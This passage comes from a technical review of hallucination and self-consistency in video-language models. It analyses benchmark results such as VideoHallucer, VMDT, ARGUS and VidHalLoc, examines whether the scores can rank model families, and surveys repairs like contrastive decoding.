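| VideoMind-7B | 76.3% | 64.6% | 49.2% | 46.8% | 29.4% | 17.8% |
| Video-R1 | 81.1% | 55.5% | 45.0% | 42.6% | 38.5% | 12.9% |
| EVA | 88.3% | 45.8% | 40.4% | 39.1% | 49.2% | 6.8% |

EVA had the best score on basic questions and the worst on pairs. Its lean towards "yes" is part of the reason. With b and h for the two accuracies, the expected paired score is

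b × h = [(b + h)/2]² − [(b − h)/2]².

The first term depends on average accuracy and the second on the lean. The second term is 0.1 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 4.5 for EVA. The two systems' expected scores differ by 10.9 points, so EVA's stronger lean explains about 40% of the gap and its lower average accuracy explains the rest.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "no" to both questions nearly as often as it answered "yes" to both, so a tendency to answer "yes" poorly explains its contradictions. This pattern would be expected if the model often could not distinguish the true claim from the false one.

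All five systems also got slightly fewer pairs right than they would if their errors were independent, whereas people got more (85%, against an expected 79.9%). People's mistakes cluster because someone who misunderstands a clip is likely to get both questions wrong, and someone who understands it gets both right. The models' mistakes do not cluster like this. On some pairs the models seem to lean towards "yes" and on others towards "no", whatever the video shows. However, pooling different types of question could produce the same pattern if some types tend to get "yes" answers and others "no".

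Only some of these pairs are contradictions. Answering that one event came both before and after another is a contradiction, but answering "yes" when asked about a recipe step that the video omits is only an error. Two "no" answers can also be compatible, since a person in a clip may be neither running nor swimming. The paired score is therefore better understood as a strict measure of accuracy than as a measure of contradiction.

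### Finding a moment and then checking it

A more direct test is to ask a model about its own earlier answer. Jung, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Consistency of Video Large Language Models in Temporal Comprehension*, first asked models when an event happens in a video. An answer counted as correct if its overlap with the true span was at least 50%. For the correct answers, they then ran four further tests:

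- *Rephrasing*: they asked again in different words, for example with a passive sentence instead of an active one.
- *Shifting*: they moved the frames of the event to another part of the video and asked again.
- *Checking the event*: they asked whether the event happens in the span that the model had just named. To catch models that always agree, they also asked about altered events and whether the event was missing from the span.
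- *Checking the parts*: they asked about single elements, such as whether a girl is outdoors.

The table shows results for 707 descriptions of events in videos about 30 seconds long. The last four columns are percentages of the moments that the model had located correctly.

| Model | Moment found | Rephrased | Shifted | Event checked | Parts checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 20.0% | 83.8% | 19.0% | 51.5% | 52.9% |
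| VTimeLLM | 27.3% | 83.2% | 26.9% | 43.7% | 49.8% |
| TimeChat | 30.5% | 82.1% | 18.5% | 45.9% | 51.2% |
| GPT-4o | 28.5% | 74.3% | 32.8% | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.6% | 85.7% | 71.7% | 65.8% | 70.8% |

When VideoLLaMA 2 (the 2024 model) had located an event correctly, it did hardly better than chance at confirming that the event was there. VTimeLLM and TimeChat, which were designed for questions about time, did no better. Guessing and always answering "yes" both score about 50% on these checks, so the models may not represent the event, or they may just tend to answer "yes".

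The shifted videos are more informative because a habit of answering "yes" doesn't affect which time span a model names. Rephrasing the question seldom changed the open models' answers much, but neither did moving the event within the video. Video-LLaVA's answers for the original and shifted videos overlapped by 80% on average, although the event's old and new positions overlapped by only about 20%. Jung and colleagues suggest that such models rely on expectations drawn from the question, for example about when people usually leave a room. Stable answers to rephrased questions are weak evidence that a model has understood the video, because a model relying on such expectations would give equally stable answers.

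Two features of the test make the models look worse. A model that guesses the right moment by luck passes the first step and then fails on the shifted video, so the low scores partly reflect lucky guesses. VideoLLaMA 2 also received only eight frames, about one every four seconds, and may not have known which seconds they came from. It could therefore recognise an event and still fail to say whether it happened "from 5 to 12 seconds".

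Training a model to find when an event happens in a video does not necessarily teach it to check whether the event happens at a given moment. After ordinary training on finding moments, TimeChat found 55.8% of them, up from 30.5%, but its checking score fell from 45.9% to 30.0%. When Jung and colleagues included checking questions in the training, the scores rose to 76.2% for finding and 58.8% for checking.

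### Attention heads that do not separate moments

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Temporal Understanding Logic Consistency in Video-Language Models via Attention Enhancement*, looked for the cause inside TimeChat. A language model has many attention heads, each of which weighs the tokens in the input separately. In TimeChat, only a small group of heads in the middle layers gave much weight to visual tokens. For these heads, the researchers calculated

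D = attention to visual tokens inside the correct time span ÷ attention to all visual tokens.

A high D means that the head concentrates on the moment when the event happens. D correlated with consistency at 0.48, for both rephrased questions and shifted videos. This accounts for about 23% of the variation in consistency, so other factors matter too. In Qwen2.5-VL, the correlation was 0.45 on questions about the order of events.

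The correlation is also hard to interpret because Li and colleagues' measure of consistency depends on accuracy. They multiplied the overlap between the model's first answer and the true span by the overlap between its second answer and the true span, so a model that gives the same wrong span twice is consistent but scores zero. The correlation may therefore show mainly that heads focused on the right moment make answers more accurate.

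The researchers tested for a causal effect by mixing the heads' attention with an ideal pattern that covered only the correct span. At full strength, this raised D from 0.30 to 0.86. The score for shifted videos rose from 45.8% to 47.7%, but scores fell from 90.2% to 88.5% for rephrased questions and from 75.3% to 73.3% for the original questions. Weaker mixing raised these scores by less than one point.

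Li and colleagues see a clear causal relationship, and the direction of the effect on shifted videos supports them. But the effect is very small, given that the intervention in effect pointed these heads to where the answer was. If unfocused attention in these heads were the main cause of the inconsistency, correcting that attention should have removed much more of the inconsistency.

Training the heads to separate moments had a larger effect in some cases. Li and colleagues penalized heads that gave similar weight to different times. With ordinary training questions about moments, TimeChat's score for shifted videos rose from 18.9% to 51.1%. With training data that included checking questions, it barely changed (47.5% and 47.4%), and in Qwen2.5-VL-7B it rose only from 21.1% to 23.7%. Training also changes the rest of the model, so even the large gain does not prove that the heads were the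 original cause.

### A statement and its negation

A model contradicts itself most clearly when it gives the same answer to a statement and its negation. The best figures for this come from tests on still images. In *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models both whether two shapes, maps or cubes match and whether they differ. The contradiction rate is the share of these question pairs in which a model gives the same answer to both questions. Guessing produces a rate of 50%, and always giving the same answer produces 100%.

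Averaged over the three tasks, the self-contradiction rate was 7% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33% for Qwen3-VL-235B, 37% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 100% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The newest of these models contradict themselves far less, but larger models do not always have lower rates, since Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a higher rate than Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that Qwen2.5-VL-72B always gave the same answer regardless of the image. They may be right, but a rate of 100% does not prove it. A model that read "differs" as "matches" would also give the same answer to both questions, even if its answers varied from image to image. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) reports that most image models did poorly on multiple-choice questions with negated statements, so a failure to process the negation is a serious alternative. Checking whether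 the answer changes with the image would distinguish the two explanations.

The same data show that a model can make many errors even when it rarely contradicts itself. On the shape task, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a statement and its negation in only 3 of 64 pairs. It still failed 15 of the 32 items, each of which required four correct answers, and at least 12 of those failures involved no such contradiction.

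### Consistency as an error detector

In VideoHallucer, Qwen2.5-VL-7B made about 57 errors per 100 pairs. Flagging every pair with two identical answers would catch 44 of them, or 78%. It would catch this many only because the researchers wrote each pair so that exactly one claim was true. A user who knows only that the two claims can't both be true could flag only the pairs where the model answered "yes" to both, which would catch 44% of the errors. In either case, the user can't tell from the contradiction which of the two answers is wrong.

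The other errors occur when the model rejects the true claim in a pair and accepts the false one, so comparing the two answers cannot reveal them.

Asking the model to check itself in the same conversation may hide contradictions. *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts* (2026) reports that models correcting their reasoning rely mainly on their own earlier text, including its hallucinations, rather than on the video. If a later answer agrees with an earlier one, that is therefore partly because the model is repeating itself. Asking the second question in a new conversation avoids this problem.

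Comparing answers from different models helps identify wrong answers more than asking one model repeatedly. Ren and Chandra (2026), in *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models*, tried to rank answers so that the wrong ones came last. They measured the error rate among the answers kept, averaged over cutoffs from the most trusted few to the full set. Adding answers from two other model families reduced this average by 14% on one benchmark and 18% on another. Showing one model four different selections of frames, including a reversed one, reduced it by less than 2%, probably because repeated answers from one model share the same faults.

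Different models can make the same mistakes too. Ren and Chandra wrote 178 two-option questions about videos that contradict common expectations and tested Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B on them. All three models gave the same wrong answer on 55.6% of the questions. When all three agreed, they were wrong 85.3% of the time, compared with 31.2% for questions whose evidence was clearly visible and did not contradict expectations.

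Chance cannot explain this agreement. The three models answered between 16.3% and 37.6% of the questions correctly, well below the 50% expected from guessing. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong together on at most 44% of the questions. They evidently shared a bias that the video did not correct. Doubling the number of frames from 8 to 16 changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

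A detector that learns to associate agreement with correctness can make such errors harder to find. Ren and Chandra trained two detectors on other datasets, where answers that agreed were usually right. On the 99 questions that all three models got wrong, both detectors ranked the wrong answers higher in trustworthiness than the models' own probabilities did.

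## Whether benchmark scores can rank the models

A claim such as "InternVL2 hallucinates less than VideoLLaMA 2" needs support from a test that includes both models, identifies their exact versions, and separates hallucinations from other errors. None of the comparisons below includes both models. They mostly test successors, in different sizes and with different kinds of questions.

### The case for a common test

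Benchmark makers still have a good argument for ranking models. Developers choose their own videos, prompts and frame counts when they report results, and a common test removes many of these differences. Because all the models answer the same questions, their order can be informative even if those questions are much harder than the ones users ask. In that case, a score of 50% would not mean that half of a model's everyday answers are wrong.

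Some models rank in the same order across tests. When Gong and colleagues ran two generations of Qwen on three hallucination benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better than Qwen2-VL-7B on each, including one that tests free descriptions. Its three-point lead on VideoHallucer's pairs could be chance, but a lead on all three benchmarks is better evidence. Large gaps are easier to reproduce. Video-ChatGPT, an early open model, did very badly in the original VideoHallucer study and again in a later test on a sample of the same videos.

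### Trust-videoLLMs

That later test is part of Trust-videoLLMs, a set of 30 tasks on truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy. In *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models up to 64 frames per video and ranked them. Claude 4 Sonnet came first, InternVL2.5-78B fifth, Qwen2.5-VL-72B seventh, Qwen2.5-VL-7B ninth and VideoLLaMA3-7B last.

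This overall ranking is a poor guide to how much a model hallucinates. VideoLLaMA3-7B came last on both groups of privacy tasks, but 12th and 17th on the two groups of truthfulness tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B came ninth overall but first on both truthfulness groups, ahead of every commercial model.

Some tasks also reward behaviour that other benchmarks penalise. Video-ChatGPT came last on both truthfulness groups but fifth on temporal robustness, which measures how little a model's accuracy drops when frames are missing or out of order. Its accuracy fell by only 0.2%. In INFACT, the benchmark of altered videos, a model loses points if it keeps its answer after the frames are scrambled.

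Wang and colleagues took 210 videos from VideoHallucer for the hallucination task. The table shows four of the models. "Lean" is the surplus of "yes" answers, in percentage points, measured as in the original study. The paper calls the figures in the first column a "bias score", but they behave like accuracy on the basic questions.

| Model | Basic questions | Hallucinated questions | Both right | Lean |
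|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 74.2% | 65.0% | 47.9% | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.4% | 85.7% | 46.1% | −18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.9% | 84.3% | 41.5% | −16.8 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 88.9% | 41.5% | 35.5% | +21.2 |

The right answer to every hallucinated question is "no", and the two Qwen models, which Wang and colleagues single out for their high scores on these questions, both strongly tend to answer "no". Qwen2.5-VL-7B beats VideoLLaMA3-7B by 43 points on hallucinated questions alone but by only 6 points on pairs, and a 6-point lead could easily be chance in a sample of this size. InternVL2.5-78B is missing from the paper's table for this task, so readers cannot check its fifth place overall against its hallucination score.

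A model's lean is not fixed either. In Gong and colleagues' run of VideoHallucer, Qwen2.5-VL-7B leaned slightly towards "yes". The two teams used different selections of videos, and their frames and prompts may have differed. Papers that name the same benchmark can also calculate or grade scores differently. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026) averages VideoHallucer's five category scores over 976 pairs, and it uses gpt-5.6-luna to grade EventHallusion descriptions, whereas the original study used GPT-4o. A ranking that combined scores from several papers would therefore mix results obtained in different ways.

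### VMDT

*VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the statement about InternVL2 and VideoLLaMA 2. It covers 19 models that answer questions about videos, including VideoLLaMA2.1-7B, VideoLLaMA2-72B, seven sizes of InternVL2.5 and three of Qwen2.5-VL. The hallucination part has 1,218 multiple-choice questions about objects, actions, counts, positions and the order of events. Some questions include irrelevant or misleading text, and others ask the model to imagine that a detail of the video were different.

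InternVL2.5-78B had the highest average score. The best models scored around 65%, and many scored about 50%. InternVL2.5-78B did better on these questions than VideoLLaMA2-72B, which is of similar size, but this result does not extend to InternVL2 or to small models. Accuracy rose with size in every family, with InternVL2.5-8B as the only exception, so comparing a 78B model with a 7B model partly measures the effect of size.

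The average also combines different failures, so two models could have the same average with opposite strengths. Models correctly answered only 32.7% of questions that contained misleading text. Potter and colleagues attribute this to models answering questions with false premises instead of declining them. Accuracy was about 35% on questions about positions and on questions about understanding scenes, where poor perception is a more likely cause.

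The choice of questions may favour some models too. Potter and colleagues selected about 50 questions for each combination of task and scenario, partly based on how a few surrogate models performed on them. If they kept the questions those models got wrong, models from the same families would be at a disadvantage.

VMDT is also one of the few sources that count refusals by VideoLLaMA 2. The researchers showed models harmful videos and asked them to describe the content and extend or help with the harmful intent. Of 990 such requests, VideoLLaMA2.1-7B refused about 2% and VideoLLaMA2-72B about 1%. The InternVL2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL models also refused no more than 2%, while GPT-4o refused 42% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 84%. A ranking by over-refusal alone might therefore put the open models near the top because they rarely refuse. But the requests avoided explicitly harmful words, so the test does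 not show how these models react to a harmless question containing the word "kill".

### Free descriptions

A multiple-choice question only tests for errors that its writer thought of. *ARGUS* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues) looked for others by asking 23 models to describe 500 videos in detail. In one case, LLaVA-OneVision-7B correctly confirmed that a clip contained one chameleon, then described two.

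GPT-4o compared each sentence of a model's description with a human description of the same video. A sentence that the human text does not support costs 1 point. A pair of correctly described actions in the wrong order costs 0.1. If a description has n sentences, of which d correctly describe actions, and the total penalty is C, then

hallucination cost = 100 × C ÷ [(n − d) + 0.1 × d(d − 1)/2].

For example, if four of a description's ten sentences are unsupported and three others describe actions correctly and in order, its cost is 100 × 4 ÷ 7.3 = 55%. This is higher than the 40% of sentences that lack support because the formula removes correct action sentences from the main part of the denominator. The cost is useful for comparing models, but it is not the share of sentences that are false.

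Reversing the roles of the two texts gives the omission cost, which measures how much of the human-written description the model left out. Without it, a model could score well by writing almost nothing. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO had a hallucination cost of 45%, close to GPT-4o's 44%, but an omission cost of 85%. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest hallucination cost, 41%, and an omission cost of about 60%.

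InternVL2-4B did worst, with a hallucination cost of 80%. The 8B version did better, but only about as well as the 1B version, so results vary widely within the InternVL2 family even on one benchmark. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored below 50% and Qwen2.5-VL-3B about 55%. The benchmark included no Video-LLaMA model.

The gap between InternVL2 and Qwen2.5-VL did not depend much on the prompt. On a sample of 50 videos, Rawal and colleagues requested three descriptions with the usual prompt and others with three new prompts. InternVL2 averaged 83.4% with both the usual and new prompts, while Qwen2.5-VL averaged 62.1% with the usual prompt and 62.9% with the new ones. Changing the judge also made little difference, since the rankings from GPT-4o and four other judges correlated at 0.86 or higher.

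This is good evidence that the InternVL2 model in that sample made more unsupported statements than the Qwen2.5-VL model. It is weaker evidence about the two model families, because Qwen2.5-VL is a generation newer. Qwen2-VL-7B is closer in age to InternVL2, and Gong and colleagues reported a figure of 55.5% for it, but they ran the test separately and it is larger than InternVL2-4B.

The number of frames can change the gaps between models, so a ranking at 16 frames may not hold at 64. Going from 2 to 64 frames lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's hallucination cost by about ten points. Qwen2.5-VL's hallucination cost first fell and then rose again at 64 frames, even though its omissions kept falling.

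### A gap that depends on the format

*No Place to Hide*, the benchmark that scores pairs of videos as well as pairs of questions, controls for incidental visual differences between videos, which the other tests do not. Two real clips usually differ in background, lighting and camera movement as well as in the action. The benchmark therefore uses generated pairs of 15-second videos with nearly the same background but a different action, object or order of events. Human reviewers removed pairs in which the background changed or the difference was unclear.

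The order of two models changed with the question format. On yes/no questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 41.7% and a model listed as "Video-LLaMA2" scored 21.5%, but on multiple choice "Video-LLaMA2" was slightly ahead, with 62.9% against 61.5%. The yes/no scores may partly reflect a bias toward answering "yes", since "Video-LLaMA2" gave that answer too often by 33 percentage points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 15.

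The entry lists Llama 2 as the language model, so it may again be the older Video-LLaMA. People scored 74.3% on the yes/no questions, so some of the generated videos or questions are probably unclear. That limits what the scores show about real footage but does not explain why the lead depends on the format.

The table sets out what these tests show about the three families. A dash means that there is no result for the family.

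| Test and format | Frames | VideoLLaMA family | InternVL family | Qwen-VL family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: overall rank, 30 tasks in mixed formats | Up to 64 | VideoLLaMA3-7B: 23rd of 23 | InternVL2.5-78B: 5th | Qwen2.5-VL-72B: 7th; 7B: 9th |
| Wang and colleagues: yes/no pairs, both right | Up to 64 | VideoLLaMA3-7B: 35.5% | – | Qwen2.5-VL-72B: 46.1%; 7B: 41.5% |
| Potter and colleagues: multiple choice | Not in main text | VideoLLaMA2.1-7B and VideoLLaMA2-72B: below InternVL2.5-78B | InternVL2.5-78B: best, about 65% | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 7B and 72B: below InternVL2.5-78B |
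| Rawal and colleagues: free description, hallucination cost (lower is better) | 16 for most models | – | InternVL2-4B: 80% | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: under 50%; 3B: about 55% |
| *No Place to Hide*: yes/no pairs | Not in main text | "Video-LLaMA2", 7B, version unclear: 21.5% | – | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: 41.7% |
| *No Place to Hide*: multiple choice, F1 score | Not in main text | "Video-LLaMA2", 7B, version unclear: 62.9% | – | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: 61.5% |

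A 78B InternVL model comes first in a test with multiple-choice questions, and a 4B InternVL model from an earlier generation comes last in a test where models write descriptions. Because the models and tasks differ, these results do not contradict each other and cannot be combined into a single rank for "InternVL".

### Can software detect the hallucinations?

Free descriptions are closer to ordinary use than multiple choice, but grading them by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers have built automatic hallucination detectors. Chen, Mahmood and Dras (2026) tested four of them in *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* They used VidHalLoc, a set of 2,000 items based on 1,090 videos. Each item has a true answer or caption and a false one that differs in a single detail, such as the colour of a pen or the order of two events. A detector gets credit only if it accepts the true version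 and rejects the false one.

| Method | Accepts true version | Rejects false version | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-S (detector) | 47.8% | 56.9% | 7.3% |
| EMScore (detector) | 66.6% | 37.1% | 6.5% |
| Owl-Con (detector) | 67.5% | 59.3% | 33.1% |
| FIFA (detector) | 44.3% | 88.9% | 34.6% |
| InternVL3.5 (14.8B) | 90.9% | 72.1% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.9% | 83.4% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 95.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
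| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 84.6% | 83.6% |

Tossing a coin for each version would get 25% of the pairs right. PAC-S and EMScore did much worse because they classified both versions the same way about 90% of the time. Both detectors measure how similar a text is to the video as a whole, and changing one detail barely affects that similarity. The detectors would be nearly useless for deciding which of two similar answers is a hallucination.

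General video models did far better than the detectors, but they made the same kinds of errors that a benchmark is meant to measure. Even Gemini 3 Flash got only 55.8% of the caption items about actions right. A video model that is weak on actions may miss other models' errors about actions when it grades them.

These results do not directly discredit ARGUS, because its judge compares two texts without the video. Human reviewers agreed with the judge 91% of the time. But ARGUS depends on the human description, so a correct detail that the description leaves out can count as a hallucination. The descriptions average 477 words for videos that average 26 seconds, which reduces this problem but cannot remove it.

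VidHalLoc also compares two current model families at 32 frames each. Qwen3-VL-8B beats a larger InternVL3.5 model by eight points, nearly all because InternVL3.5 accepted more false versions. InternVL3.5 was slightly better at accepting true ones.

### Right answers without evidence

A score can also include correct answers that had little to do with the video. Gong and colleagues used DR.V, a tool that compares claims in an answer with sampled frames, to check 900 answers about long videos. For the three systems they tested, 42% to 65% of the correct answers lacked sufficient support in the video. If two systems each got 60% right but were at opposite ends of that range, 35% of one system's answers and 21% of the other's would be both correct and supported.

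The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from an automatic tool, DR.V. On a second set of long videos, DR.V reported hallucinations in nearly 100% of outputs from every system. Giving the systems the correct stretch of video made them clearly more accurate, but DR.V's results hardly changed. Gong and colleagues suspect that long answers contain many claims and that the sampled frames miss much of the evidence for them. If so, DR.V may also have missed evidence in the first set, in which case the true share of unsupported answers there would be lower than reported.

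The researchers then asked whether existing benchmark scores predict how strongly a system's answers depend on finding the right part of the video. They measured this dependence as the difference in accuracy between the correct span and a random one, for three systems at three frame counts each. None of the five scores had a detectable correlation with it, with correlations ranging from −0.17 to +0.25.

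This evidence is weaker than it sounds. With only nine configurations, the 95% intervals all ran from −0.6 or lower to +0.6 or higher, so the analysis could have missed even a strong relationship. Dependence ranged only from 11.5 to 17.8 points, so a score had little variation to predict. The ARGUS score used in this analysis measured word overlap, not the hallucination cost.

In a larger analysis of 2,522 questions, both EVA and VideoMind answered correctly more often when the frames contained more of the evidence, but the amount of evidence in the frames did not predict whether correcting the span would change the answer. A benchmark score can therefore show that one system performs better than another without showing which part of the weaker system needs repair.

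### A fair comparison, step by step

A researcher who wanted to compare InternVL2-8B with VideoLLaMA 2 (7B) could avoid most of these problems as follows.

1. Run each model twice. In the first run, both models get the same frames, for example 16 evenly spaced ones. In the second, each uses the settings its developers recommend. The first run compares the models on equal input, and the second is closer to what a user gets. In HAVEN, Gao and colleagues let every model keep its original frame count and settings, which covers only the second kind of comparison.
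2. Fix several prompts in advance, including one that permits abstention. Use the same prompts for both models, and change the order of multiple-choice options at random.
3. Include pairs of questions with opposite answers, and ask for some free descriptions as well.
4. Include unanswerable questions. VirtueBench shows why, since InternVL and Qwen models with almost the same accuracy on answerable questions had very different abstention rates.
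5. Add harmless questions about scenes that look alarming, each matched with a plainer one. A clip of a person carrying a kitchen knife could have a twin in which the person carries a spoon. A few harmful requests are also necessary, to identify models that never refuse anything.
6. Count correct answers, wrong answers, abstentions and safety refusals separately, with another category for error messages and empty replies. Phrase-matching is too crude for this.
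7. Have two people grade a random sample of replies from each model without knowing which model wrote them. The sample should contain enough replies of every type, because a judge can agree with people 91% of the time overall and still misjudge most of one model's refusals.
8. Report confidence intervals for the difference between the models, not only for each score.

The last step is easier when both models answer the same questions. Let b be the number of questions that only the first model gets right, c the number that only the second gets right, and n the total. The difference in accuracy is (b − c) ÷ n, and its standard error is approximately

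√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] ÷ n.

With 1,000 questions, b = 130 and c = 90, the first model leads by 4.0 points, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 6.9 points. If the models had accuracies of 60% and 56% and the researcher treated their results as separate samples, the interval would run from −0.3 to 8.3, and the researcher could not rule out chance. But a model's answers to questions about the same video tend to be right or wrong together, so the simple formula can give too narrow an interval. Gong and colleagues account for this by resampling whole videos instead of single questions. They also correct for the number of comparisons, because a researcher who compares enough pairs of models will find some apparent differences by chance.

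The invented results below show why the separate counts matter. Each model gets 400 questions, of which 300 have an answer in the video: 200 yes/no questions in 100 pairs and 100 harmless questions about alarming scenes. The other 100 are unanswerable.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions: correct | 180 of 300 | 180 of 300 |
| Answerable questions: wrong | 110 | 45 |
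| Answerable questions: abstained | 7 | 45 |
| Answerable questions: safety refusal | 3 | 30 |
| Yes/no pairs: both right | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Unanswerable questions: abstained | 8 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Unanswerable questions: made up an answer | 92 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

Both models answer 60% of the answerable questions correctly, so an ordinary leaderboard would rank them equally. Model A gives 202 wrong or made-up answers and Model B gives 75, so B is much safer for someone who cannot check the answers. A cookery teacher who often asks about knives might still prefer A, because B refuses 30 of the 100 harmless questions about alarming scenes.

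## What attempted repairs reveal about the causes

A repair aimed at one supposed cause of hallucination also tests whether that cause is real. If giving the video more influence over the answer removes errors, the video probably had too little influence before. Answerability tuning and guess-aware tuning tested explanations in this way for abstention and judgement. Changes to safety training did the same for over-refusal, and a search tool did so for missing knowledge. Other repairs target false statements about what a video shows.

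A successful repair is only limited evidence about what caused an error, because the repair may change more than its designers intended. Training on a benchmark's questions can teach a model patterns specific to that benchmark along with the intended skill. A hallucination rate can fall because the model gives less detail, answers "no" more often or declines to answer. A fair test therefore also measures general accuracy, omissions and refusals.

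Supplying more frames is the simplest repair for missing ones, but it had mixed results when Gong and colleagues tried it on VideoHallucer. Going from 16 to 64 frames raised VideoMind's accuracy on basic questions from 74.8% to 79.0% but lowered Video-R1's from 81.1% to 64.1%. Video-R1's accuracy on hallucinated questions also fell, from 55.5% to 41.1%. With 64 frames, Video-R1 got no more than 5% of either kind right in the category of objects and their relations. Many of its replies, like VideoChat2's, were therefore probably neither "yes" nor "no". If so, Video-R1's drop is weak evidence of how well it perceived the videos.

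### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding tries to weaken language priors without retraining the model. At each step, the software runs the model with the real video and again with a distorted version. For every possible next token, it then calculates

adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with the video − a × score with the distorted video.

The model converts the scores into probabilities, and *a* sets the strength of the correction. If a word scores high even when the video is distorted, its score probably comes from the model's expectations, and the subtraction lowers it.

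Suppose a girl is carrying a bicycle and the model has to choose between two words. With invented scores and a = 1, the calculation is:

| Word | With the video | With the distorted video | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "riding" | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| "carrying" | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

Ordinary decoding picks "riding", and contrastive decoding picks "carrying".

With the distorted video, "riding" leads by 1.6. The real video shifts the scores by 1.2 towards "carrying", which leaves "riding" ahead by 0.4. Contrastive decoding doubles this shift to 2.4, so "carrying" wins by 0.8. In general, it takes the effect of whatever the distortion removed and multiplies it by 1 + a.

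Because the method amplifies the visual signal, it can fix an error only if the evidence already pushes the answer in the right direction, but too weakly. If the frames missed the event, there is nothing to amplify, and if the model misread the frames, the method makes the error worse. Success therefore suggests that useful evidence reached the answer. It does not show whether the prior was too strong or the visual signal too weak, because amplification helps in both cases.

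### Distorting time

The distortion determines which evidence the method amplifies. Temporal contrastive decoding (TCD), which the EventHallusion team proposed, removes frames from the second version of the video, so it mainly amplifies information about change. In tests on LLaVA-OneVision-7B reported in *SEASON* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2025), TCD raised the score on EventHallusion, the benchmark of common and uncommon events, from 60.2% to 68.5%. On VidHalluc, it raised the event-ordering score from 53.0% to 64.3% but lowered the scene-change score from 63.7% to 58.6%.

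The same repair helped with both distorted order and invented events, although the survey by Huang and colleagues attributes the first mainly to poor encoding of time and the second mainly to weak grounding in the video. At least some of LLaVA-OneVision's ordering errors occurred even though information about order had reached the language model.

SEASON is a more selective version of the method. Wu and colleagues argue that noise is a poor distortion for studying time, because it damages the pictures as well as their order. They instead blend each frame's features with the average over all frames, at every layer of the visual encoder. Each frame keeps its layout, but the differences between frames shrink. SEASON also uses a noisy version to counter errors about objects, and it weights the two for each word:

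adjusted score = (1 + a) × original − a × (w₁ × noisy + w₂ × blended), where w₁ + w₂ = 1.

SEASON sets the weights by measuring how the previous token spreads its attention over the frames. If blending the frames changes this pattern more than noise does, the blended version gets more weight. But a large change shows only that the word depends on differences between frames, which is equally true of a correct "then" and a wrong one. The weights therefore indicate what kind of evidence the word depends on, but they can't show whether it is a hallucination.

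Wu and colleagues report that SEASON outperformed all existing training-free methods on three hallucination benchmarks and also improved scores on four general benchmarks. The general results make it unlikely that SEASON only made models reject claims more often.

### Reweighting and attention

DINO-HEAL, a method from the VidHalluc team, gives more weight to the most prominent regions of each frame. It greatly improved VideoLLaMA 2's event ordering. Because it only rescales the output of the model's own encoder, it cannot add information about movement that the encoder failed to represent. The large gain has not carried over to newer models. On LLaVA-OneVision-7B, DINO-HEAL did not change the ordering or EventHallusion scores.

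*Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* compares several repairs on the same models and includes general benchmarks. Its own method slightly changes the visual tokens so that they receive less attention just before the answer begins, then uses the changed tokens as the distorted video in contrastive decoding. MotionCD, from the MHBench study, uses a reversed video instead. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The last column gives the time per answer relative to no repair, measured on the 3B model.

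| Method | VideoHallucer, both right | EventHallusion | Video-MME | MVBench | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 52.0% | 49.2% | 53.5% | 60.4% | 1.0 |
| DINO-HEAL | 52.3% | 49.5% | 53.9% | 60.5% | 1.4 |
| TCD | 51.6% | 51.3% | 53.9% | 60.6% | 2.3 |
| MotionCD | 44.4% | 52.7% | 46.5% | 54.4% | 3.1 |
| Attention-guided | 53.3% | 52.3% | 54.6% | 60.7% | 3.8 |

MotionCD has the best EventHallusion score, but it lowers general accuracy by six or seven points. It would look like the best repair in a study that used only EventHallusion.

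The attention-guided method improved all four scores, though its gain on VideoHallucer was only about 13 of 976 pairs and could be chance. On the 3B model, it raised the EventHallusion score much more, from 40.2% to 51.5%. Both Qwen models gave a valid answer to every Video-MME question, so the gains there did not come from declining to answer difficult ones. None of the benchmarks in the table scores safety refusals separately.

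The controls in this study also test the popular idea that models hallucinate because too little of their attention goes to the video. When the researchers increased the 3B model's attention to visual tokens and let it answer normally, its VideoHallucer score fell from 46.5% to 45.7% and its Video-MME score from 51.9% to 51.3%. They suspect that the extra attention went to irrelevant parts of the video. In another control, they built the distorted version by lowering attention by the same amount without changing the visual tokens. The EventHallusion score was then 38.1%, lower than the unrepaired model's. The total amount of attention therefore doesn't explain the errors or the method's success.

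The method also needs access to the model's internals, so users of commercial models cannot apply it. The researchers acknowledge that errors from missed or poorly encoded evidence may remain, as one would expect with any contrastive decoding.

### Learning which distortion to use

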